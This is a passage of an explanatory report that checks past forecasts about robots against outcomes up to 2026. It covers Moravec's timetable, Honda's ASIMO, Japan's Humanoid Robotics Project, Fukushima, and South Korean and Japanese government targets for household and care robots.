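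Giant Eagle, a supermarket chain that used Seegrid's vehicles and was its largest investor, kept the company going. Robohub's *Seegrid reorganization plan okayed by judge* reported that Giant Eagle took a 40% stake in exchange for debt, under a plan approved in January 2015. Seegrid raised another $50 million in September 2024, partly from Giant Eagle, according to Oitzman (2024) in *Seegrid secures funding, prepares to launch new autonomous lift truck*.

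Forkliftaction's *Seegrid's AMRs mark 20 million autonomous miles* (May 2026) reported that Seegrid's vehicles had driven 20 million miles by themselves. Seegrid (2026) put its fleet at over 2,500 vehicles at more than 200 sites and stated that they had caused no recordable safety incident. This does not show whether they meet the six-month rule, since a robot can stop and wait for help without injuring anyone. The vehicles now use laser scanners as well as cameras.

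Seegrid's business is real but small by Moravec's standard. In 2000 he thought perhaps a million forklift trucks could be converted, and Seegrid's whole fleet is a quarter of one percent of that. Other companies have grown larger. Sacra's *$180M/year ecomm Roomba for logistics & fulfillment* estimates that Locus Robotics, whose robots help warehouse workers collect orders, had annual revenue of about $180 million by June 2026, and gives $438 million in 2025 for the Chinese company Geekplus. Industrial demand for mobile robots appeared, but much of it came well after 2005.

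Robots did not move from factories to homes as Moravec expected. Other companies made the mapping vacuum, and Seegrid, which had one on its short list in 2008, still makes tractors and lift trucks. Vacuums did open a mass market, but they took more than two decades to gain arms. In 2025, Roborock, a Chinese manufacturer, began selling one with a small arm for picking up socks.

Navigation probably helped with other housework less than Moravec hoped because the two problems are so different. A robot vacuum can do well by avoiding most objects, but a robot that clears a table has to handle everything on it, including things that are slippery, fragile or half hidden behind one another. Twenty years of selling vacuums therefore produced excellent floor plans but very little information about how to pick up objects such as wine glasses.

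### Reasoning came before housework

The order of events looks like a bigger problem for Moravec than the dates. He put humanlike reasoning in the last generation of robots, but an AI has already helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, while no robot on sale can yet do general housework on its own. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, and released it in November 2026, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

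This does not refute the sequence, because Moravec was describing robots. He expected computers in general to reason well before 2040. In the 1991 essay he wrote that ordinary artificial intelligence would keep improving separately while robots slowly acquired perception and movement, and that its reasoning programs should be "quite superhuman" in 40 years, or by about 2031. For mathematics, a proof that people had failed to find for 167 years is good evidence that this happened at least five years before his date. His timetable rarely erred by being too late.

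The gap in 2026 between the proof and the housework also fits Moravec's paradox, and is a larger version of the contrast he described in 1991. He estimated then that an average computer was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas of reasoning such as chess, and a million times worse at perception, movement and common sense. Carnegie Mellon had two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level if someone typed in the moves, but a robot that could find and move the pieces was complicated and unreliable.

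Moravec's view of common sense has held up less well. He thought that the symbols in a reasoning program meant nothing until a person interpreted them, and that a robot's own model of the world would eventually supply the meaning. For example, he said a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle, because it had no model of people, diseases or bicycles. He expected the fastest progress on such problems to come from building robots, but chatbots learned a great deal about bicycles from text, without seeing or touching one. This counts against his view more than the proof does, since mathematics needs little knowledge of the physical world. It is fair to reply that the programs got their common sense from text written by people with bodies, but Moravec did not foresee that this would work.

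The order of Moravec's four generations also looks doubtful. He expected the first, lizard-level robots to do chores with hand-written programs, and later mouse- and monkey-level robots to add learning and simulated practice. Nobody has managed to write programs good enough for the lizard-level robot. The machines that now fold towels learned from examples, and engineers routinely train walking robots by trial and error in simulation. Even the simplest household robot has turned out to need these later techniques, so the first universal robot on sale will probably skip the lizard stage.

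Moravec stated what would prove him wrong. If robots had enough computing power to match the whole brain and still could not learn particular human or animal skills, he would conclude that brains have some ability that computers lack. By his figures, a $1,999 graphics card reached the necessary speed in 2025, though with far too little memory. One year is too short to conclude that computers lack anything in principle. The evidence against his narrower claim, that 20,000 MIPS would be enough for simple chores, is much stronger. The card is about 5,000 times as fast, and nobody has written a program that uses it to make a robot do housework competently.

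### What is still open

| Due | Claim | A test that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | A robot with the competence of larger mammals, which learns from experience (slides; encyclopedia entry of 2003) | In an ordinary home, a robot gets better at its chores from its own successes and its owner's corrections, without new software |
| 2030 | A monkey-level robot that rehearses its work (1991) | In a kitchen new to it, a robot practises a dish in simulation and then cooks it correctly at the first attempt |
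| 2040 | A freely moving machine with human intellectual abilities (1999 and 2008) | A robot solves problems as well as people do, using facts that it has gathered with its own senses |
| About 2050 | No human task beyond effective automation (talk of about 2000) | People can no longer name a job, physical or intellectual, that only a person can do well |

The claims for 2030 have a serious problem because they describe improved versions of a robot that does not exist yet. They could still come true at the same time if the first universal robot both learns and rehearses. *Robots, After All* allows more time, with later dates of about 2033 for the mouse level and 2043 for the monkey level.

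Moravec's forecast for 2040, a freely moving machine with human intellectual abilities, is vague enough to dispute. A humanoid that walks around a room while a chatbot answers questions through its loudspeaker could count, and someone could build one today. Moravec clearly meant more than this, since he also wrote that such robots would outperform people in every area, including physical work. His medical example is a better test. The diagnosis programs he knew needed a doctor to examine the patient, type in the symptoms and carry out the treatment, and by 2040 a robot should be able to do all three.

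## Japan's humanoid robots, from WABOT to ASIMO

Moravec expected useful robots to begin as carts and vacuum cleaners and gain arms later, but engineers in Japan began with the whole human shape. Waseda University started in 1970 and Honda in 1986, both hoping to build a robot that ordinary people could use. The government began funding its own programme in 1998. These machines improved steadily for decades, so they are a good test of whether robots become more useful as their bodies become more humanlike.

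### WABOT-1 and WABOT-2

Ichiro Kato, an engineer at Waseda University, had been building mechanical legs since the 1960s. In 1970 his laboratory and three others set out to develop a "personal robot" that resembled a person as much as possible. They completed WABOT-1 in 1973. According to Waseda's *WABOT*, the robot could converse in Japanese, measure the distance and direction of objects, walk, and grip and carry things with hands that had touch sensors. It used static walking, which always keeps the centre of gravity above the sole of a foot. This lets a robot stop at any moment without falling, but makes it very slow.

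The university estimated that WABOT-1 had the mental faculty of an 18-month-old child. The comparison is reasonable as a list of functions, since a child that age also walks, grasps things and knows some words. But a toddler also learns new words without a programmer and can get into cupboards around the house. The comparison is also a poor starting point for a forecast, because gaining 18 months of mental age every three years would have wrongly implied a robot with the mind of an 18-year-old by 2006.

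The Waseda group built WABOT-2 between 1980 and 1984, giving up versatility to focus on one hard task, playing an electronic organ. Kato (1988) described the result in *21st Century Developed by Robots*. The robot took about 15 seconds to read a page of unfamiliar music, then played it using 50 joints controlled by 78 small computers. One of its fingers could strike a key more than twice as fast as a person's. If someone sang along in a lower key, the robot changed key to match.

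The machine was remarkable, but playing the organ is a task that suits a robot very well. The keys stay in place and all respond to the same kind of touch, and the score specifies every action in advance. Washing a sink full of dishes offers none of these advantages, so even a robot that played like a professional was weak evidence that household robots were near.

Kato's expectations for walking were more concrete. In the summer of 1984 he expected his laboratory's walking legs to be nearly as fast as a person's by the end of the year, as Ahl reported in *Dr. Kato and his amazing robot friends* (1984). He gave a figure of 1.1 seconds for a person, which is about how long a person takes for two steps. The next model took about 1.3 seconds for one step, so on that reading it was still less than half as fast.

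In 1988 Kato also predicted that the 1990s would bring many kinds of robot with sensors and enough intelligence for a single purpose, mostly in industry. The 21st century would bring a "personal robot age", when anyone could operate machines that did many different things in homes, hospitals and schools. He expected there to be 10 million or more of these machines, apparently in Japan alone, and their number to grow as the number of computers had after the microcomputer appeared.

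The forecast for the 1990s was roughly right, because factories adopted robots with cameras and other sensors. The personal robots have not arrived, but he dated them only to the twenty-first century, so that forecast can't be proved wrong before 2100. He stated Moravec's paradox in his own words, but expected engineers to solve the difficult problems "one after another".

### How Honda's robots kept their balance

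Honda first planned a wheeled robot with two arms and a camera. Hirai, one of the managing directors of Honda's research company, explained in the 1999 article *The Honda humanoid robot* that Honda abandoned this plan because a domestic robot would have to walk round furniture and climb stairs. Honda's engineers therefore studied how people walk. They found, for example, that a person can walk without toes but can't climb stairs with fixed knees, and they designed the robot's joints accordingly.

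| Year | Machine | What it could do | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | E0 | Static walking in a straight line, 15 seconds a step | Legs only |
| About 1989 | E2 | Dynamic walking at 1.2 km/h | Legs only |
| By 1993 | E6 | Stairs, slopes and bumps of 4 cm | Legs only |
| 1996 | P2 | Walking, climbing stairs and pushing a cart without cables | 182 cm, 210 kg |
| 1997 | P3 | Much the same, on less than a third of the power | 160 cm, 130 kg |
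| 2000 | ASIMO | Smooth turns, walking at up to 1.6 km/h | 120 cm, 43 kg |
| 2005 | ASIMO | Running at 6 km/h | |
| 2011 | ASIMO | Running at 9 km/h, hopping, walking on uneven ground | |

Most of these figures come from Honda's *History of Robotics Development*. The important change was from static to dynamic walking, in which the centre of gravity can move outside the supporting foot, as it does when people walk. Dynamic walking is much faster, but the walker is always partly falling and must catch itself with the next step.

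Honda's method relied on the zero moment point, an idea from research on walking machines around 1970. It is the point on the floor about which the forces from gravity and the body's acceleration do not tend to tip the robot over. *On Humanoid Control*, a set of slides from 2006, states that a robot should keep its footing while this point stays inside the area that its feet cover, including the space between them.

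Hirai's article and an account of P2 by Honda explain how the robots applied the rule:

1. A computer works out an ideal walk, with an angle for every joint at every moment. From this it calculates where the zero moment point should be, the "desired" point.
2. Force sensors in the legs measure where the floor is actually pushing back, the centre of pressure. On a perfect floor, the two points coincide.
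3. On a bump they separate, and this creates a tipping moment equal to the distance between them multiplied by the vertical force. For P2, which weighed 210 kg, a gap of 4 cm would produce about 82 newton-metres, roughly the torque for tightening a wheel nut on a car.
4. The robot first braces itself with its feet. If its toes land on a stone, it lifts them slightly to bring the centre of pressure back. If it tilts forward, it presses its toes down. This only works up to a limit, because the centre of pressure cannot move beyond the edge of the sole.
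5. If the robot still tilts forward, it accelerates its upper body forward even harder than the ideal walk requires. This moves the desired point behind the centre of pressure, so the tipping moment now pushes the robot backward and upright. Passengers standing in a train feel the same effect when it speeds up.
6. The upper body is now too far ahead of the feet, so the robot takes a longer step.

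Toru Takenaka, who joined Honda's humanoid project in 1989, recalled in the Japan Patent Office's *Messages from Modern Inventors to the Next Generation* that the early robots were rigid and fell over when they met small bumps or walked fast. They could not take a single step with rubber or sponge under their feet, and it took six months of trials before one could cross 1 cm bumps at 3 km/h. Takenaka's group then realized that the robot was more stable when it used its fall instead of resisting it. The next time he tested a robot on a 4 cm bump, the robot walked over it, and he ran upstairs to tell his colleagues.

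Honda surprised most of the field when it showed P2 to the public in December 1996. Torikai (2006), in *Humanoid Robots Continue To Evolve*, recalled that people had generally assumed nobody could make a two-legged walking robot. Kato's machines had already walked in the laboratory, so the doubters presumably meant a stable robot that carried its own computers and battery. Either way, Honda's engineers were right to think the problem could be solved.

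Balance was hard, but steady progress was possible because the robot could measure its error as a distance between two points and correct it at once. Nobody has found a comparable measure for clearing a table, so a robot can't tell how far it is from success, and can't always tell when it has failed. Better walking was therefore a poor guide to when robots would do useful work.

### When Honda expected robots to help at home

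Honda's managers were more hopeful than its engineers in the 1990s. An executive vice president saw "big potential" for P2 in dangerous places and nursing, according to the news report *Honda develops "Human" robot* (1996). Three years later, Hirai warned that it would take a long time before such a robot did any job better than people, and that a bad choice of first job would lead to disappointment. P2 ran for only 15 minutes on a 20 kg battery, and a skilled operator had to click on a screen to show it where to go. To use a wrench, it copied the movements of a person's arm.

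ASIMO was smaller because Honda wanted it to fit into a home. Its height of 120 cm suited light switches, doorknobs and tables. Honda (2000) announced that the company's president, Hiroyuki Yoshino, hoped it would lead to "a partner for people". A year later the company offered it for rent as a guide, and by the end of 2002 four customers had rented it for reception work, at $163,000 a year. Time (2002) reported that it understood only the simplest commands and was not dexterous enough to use a mop. Masato Hirose, the senior engineer, spoke of a future machine that would do all the household chores, but he gave no date. A Honda spokesman conceded that the company could not yet draft a business strategy.

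Sony was also developing a small humanoid. Its head of robot product development, Tatsuzo Ishida, told Time that robots might become like personal computers in 10 to 20 years. Kato had made the same comparison, but it is misleading. Early personal computers were immediately useful for typing and sums, and mainly needed to become cheaper and easier to use, whereas lowering ASIMO's price would not have enabled it to do chores such as mopping the floor.

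Honda's own dates came later, and they kept moving:

| Forecast | Made | Due | Outcome by December 2026 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ishida, Sony: robots become like personal computers | 2002 | 2012–2022 | Not yet | At least 4 to 14 years, too early |
| De Braekeleer, Honda Europe: people can buy an ASIMO | 2011 | 2021–2026 | Honda retired it without selling it | Up to 5 years so far, too early |
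| Shigemi, Honda: a mass-produced robot for every household | 2014 | 2024–2034 | Not yet | No score yet |
| Yoshiike, Honda: robots that move autonomously among people, as people do | 2022 | 2032–2042, or later | Not due | No score yet |

The forecast for 2021 to 2026 came from William De Braekeleer, Honda Europe's head of public relations, whom Gulf News interviewed at a motor show. He expressed it as a hope, so it deserves less weight than the estimate that Satoshi Shigemi, ASIMO's chief engineer, gave in Wallpaper*'s *Next generation*. The 2022 estimate is from Honda's (2022) interview with Yoshiike, who had worked on ASIMO's legs for much of his career. The three men were not describing exactly the same robot. Still, between 2011 and 2022 the earliest date became eleven years later and the latest at least sixteen years later, so after a decade of work Honda's staff thought the household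 robot was no closer than before.

Japanese media reported in 2018 that Honda had stopped developing ASIMO, and its regular public shows ended in March 2022. Honda's *What We Learned From ASIMO* says the robots walked a total of 7,907 km, over 33.26 million steps, in more than 20 years. That is only about a kilometre a day for the whole fleet, mostly in demonstrations.

Honda makes fairly modest claims for the work. It believes ASIMO showed that a robot can have the physical abilities to move among people, interact with them and use its hands. For instance, ASIMO could open a bottle and pour water into a paper cup, adjusting its grip as the cup grew heavier. Honda has reused this technique in a remotely controlled robot that it wants to put to practical use in the 2030s. It concluded that two problems needed long-term research. A robot could not yet understand a home well enough to decide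 for itself what to do, and nobody could guarantee a small child's safety if the robot fell where the child was sitting.

The second problem comes from the choice of legs. A wheeled machine with a low, heavy base can stop when something goes wrong, but a robot in the middle of a dynamic step has to keep moving or fall. Honda now plans several robots with separate functions instead of one humanoid that does everything, because it expects them to be useful sooner. The guide robot it tested at Narita airport moved on balls and wheels, which was close to Honda's original plan for a wheeled robot, rejected more than thirty years earlier.

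### The Humanoid Robotics Project

P2 also led the Japanese government to fund humanoids. The Humanoid Robotics Project (HRP) ran for five fiscal years, from 1998 to early 2003, under the ministry of trade and industry. According to MIT Technology Review, the ministry hoped to see humanoids in middle-class homes by 2010. *Research and Development Trends in Robot Technology* (Komatsu, 2004) gives the project's budget as 5 billion yen, or about $40 million. This was modest for a national programme; an earlier one, on remote-controlled robots with many-jointed arms, had cost 18 billion yen.

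In its first two years, the project developed a robot body based on Honda's P3 and a cockpit for controlling it. In the remaining three, companies and institutes tried the robot in five uses: maintaining industrial plants, caring for people, driving construction machines, looking after buildings and homes, and working outdoors alongside a person. The project built four copies of the robot, according to Sonny Dreams' *HRP-1 and HRP-1S (a modified P3)*, a hobby site that quotes one of the researchers.

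People did much of the thinking in the best-known trials. In one, an operator sat in a cockpit, saw through the robot's cameras and moved its arms by moving their own. The operator had the robot take a can from a cupboard and put it in a basket. Robogaku, a Japanese archive of robotics research, describes this as the first time anyone had controlled a two-legged humanoid this way.

In another trial, HRP-1S drove a backhoe outdoors and dug with it, wearing protective clothing against rain and dust. This version of the robot ran new control software written by the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST). AIST's *Success in Having a Humanoid Robot Drive an Industrial Vehicle Outdoors* (2003) reports that a person directed the driving and digging from a distance, while the robot automatically kept its whole body balanced. The robot could not yet climb into the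 vehicle by itself, and wireless control was still to come.

AIST made a sensible case for using a humanoid here. Engineers could convert each backhoe to remote control, but a humanoid could drive any vehicle without modification and then get out to inspect the site or make a simple repair. But getting out, walking over rough ground and using tools were the things HRP-1 did worst. Time reported in 2002 that it recognized objects poorly and had trouble on rough terrain. The project missed its target of building a robot that could do hard labour in hazardous conditions.

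Japanese critics noticed the gap between robot research and practical robots early. Komatsu complained that national robot projects developed components but often stopped before building a practical system, and that researchers neglected field trials and so never learned how reliable their machines were. He cited Moravec's estimate that a $1,000 computer had the visual power of a lizard, and argued that it made more sense to start with the best shape for one task, as the makers of robot vacuums had, and add functions gradually. 荒井, a researcher at AIST, was harsher about the field as a whole, arguing in *学術的ロボット研究の問題点について* that most robot research succeeded academically but failed as practical technology.

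The robots continued to improve. HRP-2, ready by 2003, was 154 cm tall and weighed 58 kg. It could get up after falling on its backside and, unlike HRP-1S, could climb into a heavy vehicle on its own. The HRP-3 prototype of 2005 resisted dust and rain. Hirochika Inoue, who had led the project, told Torikai that a robot assistant should fetch and hold things for old people and ideally cost about as much as a car. 1X's NEO costs no more than a car, so price no longer looks like the obstacle, but getting robots to fetch and hold things dependably still is.

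Kawada, which built HRP-2, sells a factory robot called NEXTAGE that has a head and two arms but no legs. Kawada Robotics' *As a humanoid research platform* traces the business back to its walking robots. Factory floors are flat, so legs would add cost and the risk of falling for very little benefit.

### Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. People had imagined using humanoids in this kind of emergency, and plant maintenance had been one of HRP's five uses. Many in Japan asked why nobody had sent ASIMO.

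Honda had designed ASIMO for offices and museums, but the reactor buildings were dark and full of wet rubble, thick concrete blocked radio signals, and the radiation could damage electronics. ASIMO's battery lasted about half an hour. If it had fallen, it would have become another obstacle for workers, who could spend only minutes inside. HRP-3 had better protection against water and dust, but it was a research prototype that nobody had prepared for radiation or rubble.

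The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company, used remotely controlled machines on tracks instead. In April two PackBots, which iRobot had developed for the US military, entered the reactor buildings, opened doors and measured radiation. A Japanese robot called Quince went in that June and climbed to the upper floors, where it was stranded in October when its communication cable failed. Outside, contractors cleared radioactive debris, the job that HRP-1S had rehearsed in 2003. They used remotely controlled excavators, which didn't need a robot to drive them.

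Tracked robots struggled with steep stairs, narrow landings and their own cables, so legs could still be useful in a building made for people. DARPA concluded that they were, and organized its Robotics Challenge around tasks in such buildings. But the accident showed how far the humanoids of 2011 were from the uses their sponsors had chosen for them in 2000.

That November, Honda's president said the company had used ASIMO's technology in a robot arm meant for the plant, according to Gulf News. In 2013 Honda and AIST delivered a machine that could inspect places about seven metres above the floor of a reactor building. Honda made the arm, and AIST supplied the tracked base. In 2017 Honda showed a prototype disaster-response humanoid that could climb ladders, but it did not become a product.

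AIST returned to heavy labour with HRP-5P, which it presented in 2018. According to Kanehiro, Kaneko and Sakaguchi in *Toward a Society where Humanoid Robots do Heavy Labor*, the robot could carry a panel of about 13 kg. Honda had designed P2 to hold about 5 kg. More importantly, HRP-5P installed plasterboard without anyone steering it, a large advance on the backhoe trial. Besides a strong body, this required measuring the surroundings, recognizing objects, planning whole-body movements and managing the order of the steps, according to 阪口 (2019) in *人間と同じ重労働が可能な人間型ロボット試作機 HRP-5Pの開発*. HRP-5P was still a prototype demonstrating one task, fifteen years after the end of a project that was supposed to lead to working robots.

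### Beating the World Cup champions by 2050

RoboCup, an international robot football competition that Japanese researchers helped to found, has set a famous long-range target for the field. Its goal is for a team of fully autonomous humanoids to beat the most recent World Cup winners under FIFA's official rules by the middle of the century. The first tournament took place in Nagoya in 1997, about fifty years before that deadline.

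It will be unusually easy to tell whether the target has been met, because it specifies the opponent, the rules and the date, which is still 24 years away. At the 2025 tournament, adult-sized humanoids played without remote control, but with only a few to a side and on a pitch of 14 by 9 metres, less than 2% of the area of a full-sized one. They walked more than they ran, and people still had to deal with robots that fell over.

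Honda's 2011 ASIMO ran at 9 km/h, and newer humanoids are considerably faster, while professional footballers exceed 30 km/h. Safe physical contact is probably a harder problem than speed. Honda was not ready to let ASIMO fall near a child, and FIFA's rules allow players to challenge each other shoulder to shoulder, so robots playing against people will have to run into them at full speed without injuring them.

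The founders defended the fifty-year timeline by noting that about as much time passed between the first digital computers and Deep Blue's victory at chess. The comparison makes the target imaginable, but it is little evidence of whether robots will meet it, because Deep Blue did not have to act physically and relied on a person to move its pieces.

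## Government targets for robots in every home

In the 2000s, the governments of South Korea and Japan set target dates for having robots in ordinary homes, and backed them with public money and market projections. Most of those dates have passed.

### South Korea: a robot in every household by 2020

In April 2006 the New York Times reported that South Korea's Ministry of Information and Communication predicted a robot in every household between 2015 and 2020. The article, *In a Wired South Korea, Robots Will Feel Right at Home* (Onishi, 2006), also quoted Oh Sang-rok, the roboticist who managed the ministry's project, as saying, "My personal goal is to put a robot in every home by 2010."

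Chin Dae-je, then the minister, had said flatly that every household would have a robot in 2020, according to We Make Money Not Art's *In 2020, every Korean household will have a robot*. Bill Gates of Microsoft instead gave the date as 2013 in a magazine article that Econlib (2006) quoted. Gates may have confused two goals, because Oh wanted the country to rank third in the world in robotics by 2013. Chin had wanted it in the top three by 2010.

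The ministry's plan depended on keeping the robots cheap. Most of the software for sensing and processing would stay on remote computers, which the robots would reach over South Korea's fast broadband network. The robots would therefore need little computing power of their own, and the ministry thought they could sell for $1,000 to $2,000. The ministry could also monitor them remotely and look for bugs.

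This saved money on processors, which were getting cheaper anyway, but did nothing about arms and hands. One of the robots, Jupiter, was two feet tall, with a monitor in its chest and a round head whose eyes changed shape. It recognized faces and voices, recited a nursery rhyme and danced. The ministry's other ideas included reading to children, watching the house and ordering pizza. A phone or a smart speaker can now do most of these things without needing to move. The plan also included cleaning, but Yujin Robot, the company that demonstrated Jupiter, already sold a cheaper machine for that, a small $500 robot vacuum that was a popular gift for newlyweds. It had sold only 100 of its networked prototypes, mostly to universities and research institutes.

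The ministry tested three types of robot in 64 randomly chosen homes and two post offices in late 2005. Oh described the results as mixed. Onishi reported plans for a second trial in 650 homes in October 2006, but by July the planned number had grown to 1,000 homes and 40 kindergartens, according to *Robots to do household work in S. Korea* (2006). Owners were to control half of these robots remotely from their mobile phones, so even a successful trial would have provided little evidence that robots could work on their own. The trials did not lead to a mass market, and a new government abolished the ministry in 2008, twelve years before the target date of its prediction.

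South Korea had about 21 million households in 2020, and most had no robot, not even a robot vacuum. From 2002 to 2020, iRobot sold about 30 million home robots worldwide. South Korea therefore missed the target of a robot in every home by 2020. Chin had worded it as a forecast, and the date was at least six years too early.

Officials had some reason for confidence. The government had helped bring broadband to 72% of households in about five years, and household robots were one of nine products in the same ministry's industrial strategy, according to Tom's Hardware's *South Korea wants to place a robot in every home*. But broadband already worked when the government began to promote it, and the remaining problems were mostly cables, prices and training. Subsidies are much less reliable at producing a new technology than at quickly spreading one that already works.

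Some of the roboticists involved were more cautious than the ministry. Kim Mun-sang, who directed a joint government-industry project with about 500 scientists, said that networked robots lacked a "killer app" and that conditions would not be right for another five to ten years. But Oh, who gave the most optimistic date, was also a roboticist.

### Innovation 25 and the Inobe family

Japan's government described life with robots in more detail in Innovation 25, a plan for Japanese society in 2025 that Prime Minister Shinzo Abe introduced in February 2007. The medical scientist Kiyoshi Kurokawa chaired the seven-member council that drew it up. The council included company executives and a computer scientist, but no roboticist.

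The plan included a story about a day in the life of the Inobe family, whose name is a pun on "innovation". In the story, a married couple, their son and daughter, and the husband's parents live with a robot called Inobe-kun, which helps with the housework and keeps the family company.

In 2025, no robot on sale could do what Inobe-kun does. Only about 4% of Japanese households contained three generations, as the family in the plan did, while more than a third were people living alone. The plan's predictions were more accurate for devices that handle information. For example, it described a headset that would let people talk to foreigners in any language, and by 2025 several companies sold earphones that translate speech, though not for every language.

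The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson criticized the plan in a 2010 essay for The American Interest. In her account, politicians hoped that household robots would free women from housework and care so that they would have more children, and spare Japan from admitting large numbers of foreign workers. She thought the plan used robots to preserve an old social order by avoiding changes to the position of women and protecting the belief that Japan is ethnically homogeneous. She also cited a women's association that blamed the low birth rate on the cost of education, a shortage of childcare and very long working hours, which a robot that cleans the house would not fix.

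Later events support much of her criticism. Japan's fertility rate fell from about 1.3 children per woman when she was writing to 1.15 in 2024. The country eased its labour shortage largely by employing more women and foreign workers, which she said its politicians preferred to avoid. The share of women aged 15 to 64 with a job rose from under 60% in 2006 to about 74% in 2024, although many of these jobs were part-time. The number of foreign workers rose from under half a million in 2008 to 2.3 million in 2024.

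Robertson was less sceptical about the robots themselves. She wrote that each Japanese household was likely to own at least one by 2016, when the market was expected to exceed 18.6 million units. These predictions are hard to reconcile, because 18.6 million robots would have been enough for only about a third of Japan's more than 50 million households. In 2016 fewer than one home in ten had even a robot vacuum. Critics of a technology policy can exaggerate the technology as much as supporters do, because a powerful machine makes the social question seem more urgent.

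### Market projections and the New Robot Strategy

In 2001 the Japan Robot Association, which represents manufacturers, forecast a Japanese robot market of 3 trillion yen in 2010 and 8 trillion yen in 2025. According to Econlib, the association also predicted that personal robots alone would be worth more than $50 billion a year worldwide by 2025. In 2010 Japan's industry ministry and its technology agency, NEDO, projected a market of 2.9 trillion yen in 2020, 5.3 trillion in 2025 and 9.7 trillion in 2035, about half of it from service robots.

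*AIロボティクス検討会 参考資料* (経済産業省, 2025), a set of slides from the same ministry, puts the 2022 world market at 2.8 trillion yen for service robots and 0.8 trillion for industrial robots. Japanese companies had 11.7% of the first and 65.9% of the second, or about 0.33 trillion and 0.53 trillion yen, for a total of 0.86 trillion. The comparison with the 2010 projection is imperfect because the projection also covered farm machines and other products containing robot technology. The association's count of industrial robots is higher, at about 1 trillion yen, because it includes machines that place components on circuit boards. Even with that figure, the 2022 total was less than half of what the ministry had projected for 2020.

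The $50 billion forecast probably failed too. The world market for all service robots, including those for hospitals and warehouses, was about $21 billion in 2022 and would have had to more than double in three years to reach the forecast.

In February 2015 the Japanese government set targets for 2020 in its *New Robot Strategy* (Headquarters for Japan's Economic Revitalization, 2015). It called for projects worth 100 billion yen, including private investment, and promised goals and an action plan for each sector. Sales of robots for manufacturing were to double from 600 billion to 1.2 trillion yen, and sales for services and other uses outside manufacturing to grow twentyfold, from 60 billion to 1.2 trillion yen.

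| Figure | Made | Due | Outcome by December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot association: Japanese market of 8 trillion yen | 2001 | 2025 | 0.9 to 1.4 trillion in 2022 | Too early |
| Ministry and NEDO: 2.9 trillion yen | 2010 | 2020 | 0.9 to 1.4 trillion in 2022 | At least 2 years, too early |
| Ministry and NEDO: 9.7 trillion yen | 2010 | 2035 | Not due | No score yet |
| New Robot Strategy: 1.2 trillion yen in manufacturing | 2015 | 2020 | About 0.8 trillion in 2020 | Missed |
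| New Robot Strategy: 1.2 trillion yen outside manufacturing | 2015 | 2020 | About 0.3 trillion in 2022 | Missed |
| One or more robots in each Japanese household, cited by Robertson | 2010 | 2016 | Not yet | At least 10 years, too early |

To reach 9.7 trillion yen by 2035, the market would need to grow 16 to 21% a year from its 2022 level, depending on which count of industrial robots is used. That is possible if humanoids keep selling as they have in 2026, but most of them come from Chinese companies.

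The factory target came closest to being met because factories already had uses for robots. The government also did well on goals that depended on its own actions. The strategy proposed a robot Olympics, for example, which the government held as the World Robot Summit in 2021 after a pandemic delay.

Officials argued that ambitious targets speed up innovation. The strategy argued that a specific, shared goal would bring researchers, manufacturers and customers together, and that developers should aim beyond conventional technology. This is reasonable, because a company may not design a robot until it has customers, who can't order one until it has been designed. A public target may persuade both to start. On this view, a country may gain more by reaching half of a high target than by fully meeting a low one.

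However, the argument doesn't make the targets good predictions, and the strategy's text was more cautious than its targets. It noted the view that robots were still far worse than people at handling varied situations and that nobody should expect a dramatic leap in the medium term, but twentyfold growth in about five years would have been such a leap.

The strategy also widened the definition of a robot. The industry ministry's 2006 definition required sensors, a control system and moving parts, but the 2015 strategy suggested that better sensors and AI could turn cars, household appliances, mobile phones and houses into robots. By that standard, nearly every home in Japan already had one. A broad definition may be useful for industrial policy, but it would let officials claim success even if people had just as much housework to do.

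### What happened to care robots

Elder care was the use of robots with the strongest political support in Japan. The New Robot Strategy aimed for a 50 billion yen market for care robots by 2020, and the national government had spent more than $300 million developing them by 2018. Yet a national survey of over 9,000 care institutions found that only about 10% had introduced any care robot by 2019.

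James Wright, an anthropologist, watched staff try out three robots in a care home near Tokyo and described the results in *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023). Carers soon stopped using Hug, a machine for lifting people out of bed or a wheelchair, because moving it between rooms took time they would otherwise have spent with residents. Paro, a furry robot seal, was more popular, but one resident kept trying to peel off its fur, and another became so attached that she would not eat or go to bed without it. Pepper, a humanoid on wheels, led exercise sessions, but a carer had to stand beside it and copy its movements to get residents to join in.

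The robots therefore created work instead of saving it. Staff had to move, clean, charge and supervise them, which left less time to talk to residents. One care home is a small sample, and better robots might need less attention. But Wright's observations show that a machine can perform its task correctly and still be a burden, which its builders would not discover in a demonstration. They also count against the common idea, which Robertson partly shared, that Japanese people are unusually ready to accept robots, since the carers judged the machines by whether they helped.

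Care devices that watch or record have spread more easily than those that lift. AMED, Japan's medical research funding agency, found that monitoring and other information systems were the most developed and widely adopted types of care robot, while some other types were making little progress. Most monitoring systems are sensors that alert staff when someone gets out of bed, which is useful, but few people would recognize them as the robots in the government's plans.

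In slides from June 2026, the health ministry still expected to need 2.72 million care workers in fiscal 2040, about 570,000 more than in 2022. Its remedies include raising pay, retaining existing staff, increasing productivity and recruiting from abroad. Robots can contribute to productivity, but the ministry is evidently not counting on them to replace the missing workers.

### Ten million AI robots by 2040

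Sanae Takaichi was the minister responsible for Innovation 25. In March 2026, nineteen years later, a council set up by her cabinet announced draft targets for AI robots, according to Seisanzai Japan's *Japan targets JPY 20 trillion AI robot market by 2040* (2026). Under these targets, Japan would win over 30% of a world market worth 60 trillion yen by 2040, or about 20 trillion yen. The government's overview of the plan that month, 内閣官房's *AIロボティクス戦略 概要*, did not give a number of robots. An amendment on 27 May added a figure of about 10 million robots in use across Japan by 2040.

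The 60 trillion yen total comes from the consulting firm McKinsey. In the McKinsey scenario that Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry used, China wins more than half of the market. If Japan takes more than 30%, less than 20% remains for the United States, South Korea, Europe and everyone else. But the plan's goal is for Japan to join the United States and China as a third major power in robotics, which is inconsistent with using both McKinsey's total and its market split.

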